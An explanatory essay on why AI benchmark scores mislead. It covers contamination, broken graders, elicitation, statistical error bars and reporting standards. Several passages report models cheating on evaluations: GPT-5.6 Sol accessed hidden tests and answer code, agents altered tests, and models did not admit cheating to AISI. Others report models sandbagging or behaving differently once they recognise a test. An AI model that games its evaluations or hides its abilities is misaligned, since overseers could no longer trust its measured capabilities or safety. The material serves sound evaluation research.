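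To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task's description and fix when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting them and recommended that other developers do the same.

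This is strong evidence that models from three companies had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much their scores gained, because OpenAI gave examples of memorised tasks rather than a count. The 31 nearly impossible tasks give some idea of how large the gain could be. They account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Faulty tests also increase the advantage of memorisation. When a test requires a name that the task does not state, a model that has memorised the original fix can pass, while an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix will probably fail.

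A model can also find answers during the test. NIST describes agents that looked through a SWE-bench project's history and found information about later versions of the code. In logs from its own evaluations, CAISI found that models had succeeded this way in at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs and 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Those rates are too low to change most comparisons, but they include only cases visible in the logs, which seldom contain evidence that a model learned an answer in training.

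A publisher can offer evidence against contamination by using tasks written after the model's training data ends, or tasks kept private. It can also switch off internet access, search the logs for copied solutions, and question the model about the items as OpenAI did. A model that fails to recite an item may still have benefited from it. OpenAI compares this to students who do better after seeing exam questions in advance, even if they have not memorised the answers. A similar score on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty is therefore stronger evidence against contamination than a failed attempt to make the model recite the old ones.

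### Faulty grading

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. If that is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be for incomplete fixes, because the engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little and could accept them.

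Grading errors can therefore raise or lower a score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, checking each for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven in outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how results were reported, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

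The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service. Its designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible, for example by having a customer ask to change a ticket that does not allow changes. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse. For these tasks, the grader checks only that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty answer also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time.

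| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Empty answers pass the impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary too few features of the input | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
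| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues say that such faults can distort scores by up to 100% in relative terms. The most extreme results in the table show what an empty or dishonest agent could achieve, so they do not mean that published scores for real models were wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from actual attempts by AI systems, so they are better evidence of the errors readers have encountered in practice.

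More capable models can themselves find and exploit weaknesses in a grader. This spoiled a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model obtained information about hidden tests in one task and hidden code that described the expected answer in another. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when such attempts counted as failures, as METR normally counts them, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The trade publication Research & Development World reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) and that METR did not regard any of the figures as robust.

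When a model cheats on a task, it is unclear how to score the attempt, because the model might or might not have been able to do the task honestly. Counting such attempts as failures may underrate the model, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed much of the evidence about the longest tasks, which mattered most for the estimate.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. It found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. NIST describes a different result from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible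 versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. In their tests, more capable models generally cheated more often. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither gives a general rule for how much to distrust a given model's score.

A publisher can test the grader before using it. A correct reference solution should pass and an empty answer should fail. People should also check the grader's marks on a sample of real attempts and investigate strange patterns. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of task in trial runs. They found a shortcut in the setup, and success rates fell by 10% when they removed it. This fix and a correction to another check together removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

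Publishers can deal with models that exploit the grader by reviewing transcripts and reporting the score both with and without the suspect passes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which human review cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. Reporting both numbers shows readers how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement. Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this review, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to it.

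### Elicitation

If a model solves a task legitimately, it can do that task, at least under the test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have brought it out. A vague prompt can mislead a capable model, and a small computing budget can stop it before it finishes. A model may also refuse a task it could do because the task looks dangerous. These all count as failures, so a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do, unless contamination or faulty grading has inflated it.

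A score can fall well below what a model can do if the test budget is too small. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did better on similar tests when the harness, the software that runs the model through a task, preserved the relevant information from earlier steps as the work grew longer.

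Scores that give only a lower bound on capability are a particular problem when the question is whether a model is dangerous. If a model succeeds at an attack on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success, and may not mind the failures if each attempt is cheap. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. Some developers may also prefer a low score, which is easy to get through weak elicitation. For example, they might want one to qualify for the EU rule that eases obligations for a model no more capable than an accepted reference model.

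Elicitation can also make a score too high if the tester tunes the setup on the same items that produce the final result. If 20 equally good prompts give Model A scores that vary by luck between 65% and 71%, a tester who tries them all and publishes the best result will report 71%, but the same prompt would probably do worse on new tasks. A prompt can also suit quirks of the test items, such as an unusual answer format, without helping on other items.

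The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for early experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Holding items back shrinks the final test, so with 400 coding tasks, only 80 to 120 would count towards the published result. On 100 tasks, a four-point gap between A and B would be a difference of four tasks. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

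Comparing models is also difficult because a prompt that suits model A may not suit model B. Under the network's guidance, testers always grade both models the same way, but whether they use the same prompts and settings or adapt them to each model depends on what they want to learn. For example, a company that plans to put one of the two models into its existing software, without changing the software, needs to test both with the same prompts and settings. If a regulator wants to know what a determined attacker could do with model A, the test should use the prompts and settings that work best for A.

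OpenAI makes a similar distinction, but adds that a controlled comparison should also fix the budget and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. Testers who optimise the setup for each model separately should call the result a comparison of systems, not models.

A graph of the score against the computing power used is the most useful evidence of adequate elicitation. If the line flattens out, more computing power of the same kind would probably not change the result much, though a better harness still might. The publisher can also report how many tasks the model refused, list the settings tried and rejected, and confirm that it did not look at the final test items while tuning.

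### Evaluation awareness

Using a test result to predict how a model will behave in deployment assumes that it behaves in much the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine this assumption. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result may be a poor predictor of what it will do for ordinary users, just as a driving test may not show how someone drives without an examiner in the car.

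*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, explains why it matters for governance if models behave differently when tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies that link decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds, and evaluations help show whether a model has reached them. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear to be below a threshold it has passed, and one that behaves better in tests than in use could appear safer than it is.

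Models now commonly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. In a test cited by OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research looked for signs that GPT-5.5 recognised an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of samples where the model had a reason to underperform, and in none of the comparison samples.

Awareness does not always change a model's behaviour. In Apollo's test, GPT-5.5 had information suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities, yet it answered almost every question correctly. This is evidence against sandbagging in this case, although the model's awareness makes the result less reassuring.

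Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six had lower success rates in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In a separate experiment, telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes changed it in opposite directions.

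*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the drop may have come from knowing the purpose of the test, as Hsu and Arnesen would predict. Peralice calls the findings very tentative. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the comparison used one task.

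Evaluation awareness is the hardest of these problems to rule out. The International Network asks evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses and to discuss its likely effect, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing test results with behaviour in real use gives better evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Outside evaluators rarely have access to records of real use, so regulators and buyers mostly depend on the developer for this comparison.

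### Internal and external validity

Contamination and faulty grading mainly threaten internal validity, because the score then poorly reflects what happened in the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a model could pass because it remembered a fix, or fail even though it had written a correct one. Evaluation awareness mainly threatens external validity. If Fable 5.2 takes a shortcut in 7% of runs after reading that it is in a benchmark, that rate may be accurate for those conditions, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate in an office, where the model reads no such statement.

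The way a tester elicits answers from a model can make a score misleading in two ways. Tuning prompts on the final test items is an error of method, and it makes the score too high even for other tasks of the same kind under the same conditions. A tester who avoids this error can still get a misleading picture of the model in use by testing it with a much smaller budget than real users will have.

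Repeating a test faithfully does not remove any of these errors, so the new score could match the old one almost exactly and be wrong for the same reasons. If someone reran GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified with the original harness and settings, the model would still have memorized some of the fixes, and the tests would still reject correct work. The same budget would cut off the same kinds of long attempt, a prompt tuned to those tasks would still suit them, and any clue that the model was being tested would still be there.

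## Statistical uncertainty in scores

Even a test with sound tasks, a reliable grader and careful elicitation would give a slightly different score if someone ran it again. The tester could have picked 400 other coding tasks of the same kind, and Model A might have scored a little higher or lower on them. Model A might also pass a few more or fewer of the same tasks on a second attempt. If a person or language model grades the answers, another grader might disagree about some of them.

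*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is an early and influential account of how to calculate the statistical uncertainty in language model scores. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical population of questions. The standard error then measures how far a score typically falls from the score the model would get on the whole population.

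### The gap between Models A and B

For a test that each task can only pass or fail, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. For A this is √(0.68 × 0.32/400), or 2.3 percentage points, and for B it is 2.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a tester repeated the whole procedure many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A's interval runs from 63.4% to 72.6%, and B's from 59.3% to 68.7%.

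If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 3.35 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from about −2.6 to 10.6 points. A reader can calculate this from just the two percentages and the number of tasks.

But A and B attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models task by task. Suppose both models solve 220 tasks, A alone solves 52, B alone solves 36, and neither solves the other 92. If a is the number that only A solves and b the number that only B solves, the paired standard error is

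√( [ (a + b)/n − ((a − b)/n)² ] / n )

The standard error of the difference is √((0.22 − 0.0016)/400), or about 2.3 points, which narrows the interval to between −0.6 and 8.6 points. The interval still includes zero, but this does not show that the models are equally good, because the results are compatible with anything from B being very slightly better to A being better by eight points.

If the models disagree at the same rate, the tester would need about 525 tasks to reduce the half-width of the interval to 4 points. An observed gap of 4 points would then be right at the edge of significance. But if the true gap is 4 points, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the true gap, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 1,070 tasks. Miller's own example, with a 3-point gap and different assumptions, requires 969, and Miller suggests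 that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

Many benchmarks are far smaller, and these formulas rely on an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the first formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, an older method, gives a range of about 84% to 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the usual approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

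### These tasks or all similar tasks

A tester may want to know how well a model does on a particular benchmark, or how well it would do on all tasks like those in it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. They argue that evaluators often give a single percentage without making clear which one they mean. The percentage may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next, because the tasks are fixed. The uncertainty in generalized accuracy also depends on which tasks were chosen.

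The difference can be large. In the earlier example with five attempts per task, B solved 200 tasks every time and another 140 only twice.

| What the tester wants to know | What could have come out differently | 95% interval around B's 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 400 tasks | B's attempts | 62.7% to 65.3% |
| Accuracy on all similar tasks | B's attempts and the choice of tasks | 60.0% to 68.0% |

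Model A solved the same 272 tasks every time, so it is clearly ahead on these 400 tasks. If the two scores are independent, A's lead across all similar tasks could be anywhere from −2 to 10 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two real models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each item together. In a simple version,

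log( p/(1 − p) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

where p is the probability that the model solves the item. The left-hand side, the log-odds, converts a probability into a number that can take any value. A model with a 68% chance on an item of average difficulty has a 44% chance on an item one unit harder. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each model's ability as a fixed quantity but treats the item difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. It can therefore estimate how a model would do on new items from that distribution. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a related formula to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper.

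Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but generally with narrower intervals. Applying the ordinary standard error to benchmark accuracy made the intervals too wide, because it included uncertainty from sampling items even though the items were fixed.

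The method also gave information about the benchmarks. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. These gains depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a badly specified GLMM can give a precise but wrong answer.

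### Clustered tasks

All the intervals above assume that each task is an independent draw. Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several repairs to one program, and a model that does well on one task in a group tends to do well on the others. Such a benchmark provides less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Miller recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

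Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 400 coding tasks came from 40 software projects, with ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.1 in the task-by-task differences between A and B, the design effect would be 1.9. The 400 tasks would give about as much precision as 210 independent ones, and the paired interval for A's lead would widen to about −2.3 to 10.3.

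Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing problems from fewer templates affects the precision of scores on GSM-Symbolic, where each template generates many variants of the same arithmetic problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 points across repeated draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the sample had ten variants from each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide for both samples, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks picked at random.

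A tester with only a few groups of tasks cannot reliably estimate from them how much groups differ. Qiu suggests using earlier results instead. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical change in precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

### Repeated runs and pass@k

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They ran three models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified. Within each of the 12 combinations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. At the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement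 takes 36. These figures account for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, but not for uncertainty about performance on other tasks.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model's inconsistency. In the invented case, five attempts per task lower the standard error of B's generalized accuracy from 2.4 to 2.0 points, but no number of attempts could bring it below 1.9. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers as new questions. Treating B's 2,000 attempts as 2,000 independent tasks would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, roughly half the correct figure.

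Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to make scores steadier, because this can change the score itself. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent, DeepSWE-preview with a simple scaffold, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Repeated attempts also allow measures other than average success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task, averaged over all tasks. If a tester made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

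1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. For a task that B solved twice in five attempts, three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no success, so the estimate for two attempts is 70%. Over the whole benchmark, B's pass@1 is 64%, its pass@2 is 74.5% and its pass@5 is 85%. A related measure, written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For B it falls from 64% to 53.5% for two attempts and 50% for five. Model A scores 68% on every one of these measures because its results never vary.

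The differences are just as large for real agents. With its own training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Readers would therefore learn very little from a table that compared one developer's pass@5 with another's pass@1. Rankings based on pass@k can also need many attempts to become stable. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian average with an interval instead, and reports that this gave more stable rankings from fewer samples on mathematics competitions.

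### Many models in one table

A 95% interval leaves a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models. A table of four models contains six pairs, so a reader who looks for any significant difference has six chances to be misled. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, in which at least one pair appeared to differ significantly 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%.

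Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models of similar ability on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. In a test of nine models in *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. A company that had decided to buy either A or B before seeing any scores would not need this correction, since it planned only one comparison.

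The top score in a table is also likely to be too high, because a model usually needs some luck as well as ability to come first among close rivals. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" by repeatedly ranking the models on smaller samples of tasks and measuring how far each winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Two of the 173 systems on their SWE-bench Verified leaderboard tied for first place with 79.2%, a score they estimated was inflated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than this estimated inflation. Xu and colleagues placed 13 systems in a leading group whose order the benchmark could not determine.

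### Practice since 2024

For years before Miller's paper, researchers in language processing had called for significance tests and larger samples. Miller also credits the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and the report on Meta's Llama 3 models with publishing confidence intervals. Miller's paper put the main formulas in one place. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) applies Miller's approximations to coding agents, and Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of models.

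Others think evaluations need more than error bars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a safety rule that applies once a model answers 25% of a benchmark correctly. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky would make little sense, since on 400 tasks the interval around either score extends about 4 points each way. The paper recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which resemble NIST's GLMM and share information between related groups of tasks. This helps when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation, as can happen when each attempt is expensive. The institute has released HiBayES as free software that reads logs from Inspect, a widely used evaluation harness.

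Better tools are not yet normal practice. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed, most of which predate Miller's paper. In a more recent review of fairness tests for AI hiring tools, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as still largely absent from AI evaluation.

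### Errors that more tasks do not reduce

Sampling error can be a smaller problem than faulty grading. The paired interval for A's lead extends 4.6 points each way, whereas grading faults have shifted scores on some benchmarks by around 30 points. A tester with a limited budget may therefore do more good by repairing the grader than by adding tasks. The interval is still worth reporting, because it takes very little work to calculate once the test is over and because readers have less reason to look for a deeper explanation of a gap that chance alone could explain.

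The more serious danger is that a narrow interval makes a biased score look trustworthy. Suppose the grader passes 95% of correct programs but also 20% of faulty ones. A score of 68% then means that A solved about 64% of the tasks. With 40,000 tasks instead of 400, the interval would run from about 67.5% to 68.5% and exclude the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such a score by using human marks on a sample of answers to estimate the grader's two error rates. The correction has its own uncertainty, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it may fail if a tester estimates the error rates on one model and applies them to another.

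Graders can also disagree. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result, and disagreement between judges about particular answers for another 16.7%. In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they narrowed while the error from the choice of judge stayed the same. Using several judges and prompts reduces this error, but it does not correct mistakes that all the judges share. Detecting those requires answers whose correct marks are already known.

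The choice of tasks can cause the same problem without any grading error. A's lead over B disappears if the benchmark has equal numbers of Java and Python tasks. If a tester collected 40,000 tasks with the original three-to-one mix and got the same success rates, the paired interval for A's lead would run from about 3.5 to 4.5 points. For a company that writes as much Java as Python, this narrower interval would exclude the correct value of zero, which the original interval of −0.6 to 8.6 included.

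## Transparency: what a result must disclose

Readers cannot tell that A's lead depends on having three Python tasks for every Java task unless the tester publishes the mix. Transparency here means disclosing the test's procedure. A result can have any of the other kinds of openness that people call transparency while its procedure stays hidden.

When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can run their own tests, but they may still not know how the developer got its scores. Open test data lets readers inspect the tasks, but not what a particular tester did with them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The tasks were public, but the testers had used different scaffolds. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still did not know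 which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

Evaluators with deep access to a model may be able to run a better test by switching off its safeguards, but they might still publish only a score. Explanations of a model's behaviour cover why the model gave an answer, but not how the tester chose the question or marked the reply.

Disclosing how a test was run can let readers find a flaw in it. In 2025 OpenAI's report on its model o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. The report mentioned that models had to pick a single answer to each question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which models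 must pick every correct option. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the equal scores may only have shown that the easier format could not separate the two models. Readers could suspect this because OpenAI had disclosed the format, but they needed SecureBio's results to learn how much the format mattered.

Readers also have to take most disclosures on trust. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody can easily verify everything in a detailed report, and notes that other industries deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Still, outsiders can more easily disprove a specific false statement, such as a wrong number of tasks, than a vague one.

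### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed requirements for reporting tests of AI models. The table combines its main points with others from ISED, Staufer and colleagues, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi. The entries for Models A and B are invented.

| What to state | Models A and B | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and claim | To compare the models at writing short functions | The tasks may suit this claim but not a broader one |
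| Exact model version | Full version names, dates of the runs, reasoning effort, safeguards on | The provider may since have changed the model |
| Items and exclusions | 400 tasks, 300 in Python and 100 in Java; 12 others left out because of faulty checks | The mix or the exclusions may favour one model |
| Prompts and tools | Full prompt, scaffold version, no internet access | Another set-up might reverse the order |
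| Budget and attempts | Ten minutes and one attempt per task | More time or attempts could raise either score |
| Grader and its validation | A program ran the checks; two engineers re-marked 50 answers and disagreed with one mark | The grader may make mistakes |
| Baselines | Professional programmers solved 81% of a sample of 60 tasks | 68% means little without a comparison |
| Uncertainty | A leads by 4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 8.6 | The lead may be due to chance |
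| Who ran and paid for the test | A's developer did both | The tester had an interest in the result |
| What the tester withheld | 380 of the tasks, to keep them out of training data | Readers can inspect only 20 tasks |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi want results to include the date of the runs, because a provider can point a model's name at a newer version without notice. SecureBio was more specific in a report on a model before its release, stating that it had tested the more recent of two pre-release versions at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. When a developer tests a version that it does not release, McCaslin and colleagues also want an estimate of how that version differs in ability from the released one.

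Testers sometimes run only part of a benchmark to save money. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. A partial run is reasonable as long as the tester discloses it and explains how they chose the tasks. In one system card, OpenAI explains that it built a set of safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Without that explanation, readers might expect the same error rates in ordinary conversations.

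The entry on budget and attempts should also say how the tester combined the attempts, for instance by having a separate program pick the best of a thousand.

If people graded the answers, the report should give their qualifications and instructions, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If a language model did the grading, the report should give the model's name, its prompt, and how well its grades matched human ones.

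### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and interpretation. The last category includes less common questions, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before the model's release and whether its members disagreed about them.

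Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. On uncertainty, for example, a developer earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point for also stating the number of runs. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They grade only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the problems.

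For full credit on one criterion, a developer has to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, explain why, and say whether it chose these thresholds before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. They assume that the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. Ruling out an ability also depends on good elicitation. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of the skill, so more testing is needed. Some developers already publish such thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists them among the methodological details in a system card from Anthropic.

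Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to compare. At least one report fully satisfied eight of these for at least one test, and the reports satisfied another eight only partially, if at all. No report met the remaining seven.

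Reports on single tests met fewer criteria than these combined figures suggest. OpenAI met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and on 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test met 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another's reporting practices. However, none of them gave an example question, fully described their elicitation, or said which results would have changed their conclusion. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

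Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. This comparison is much more informative about risk. The virology result favors Gemini because the experts took a harder format of the test than the model did. Reed and colleagues disclose this beneath the graph, so readers can discount that result.

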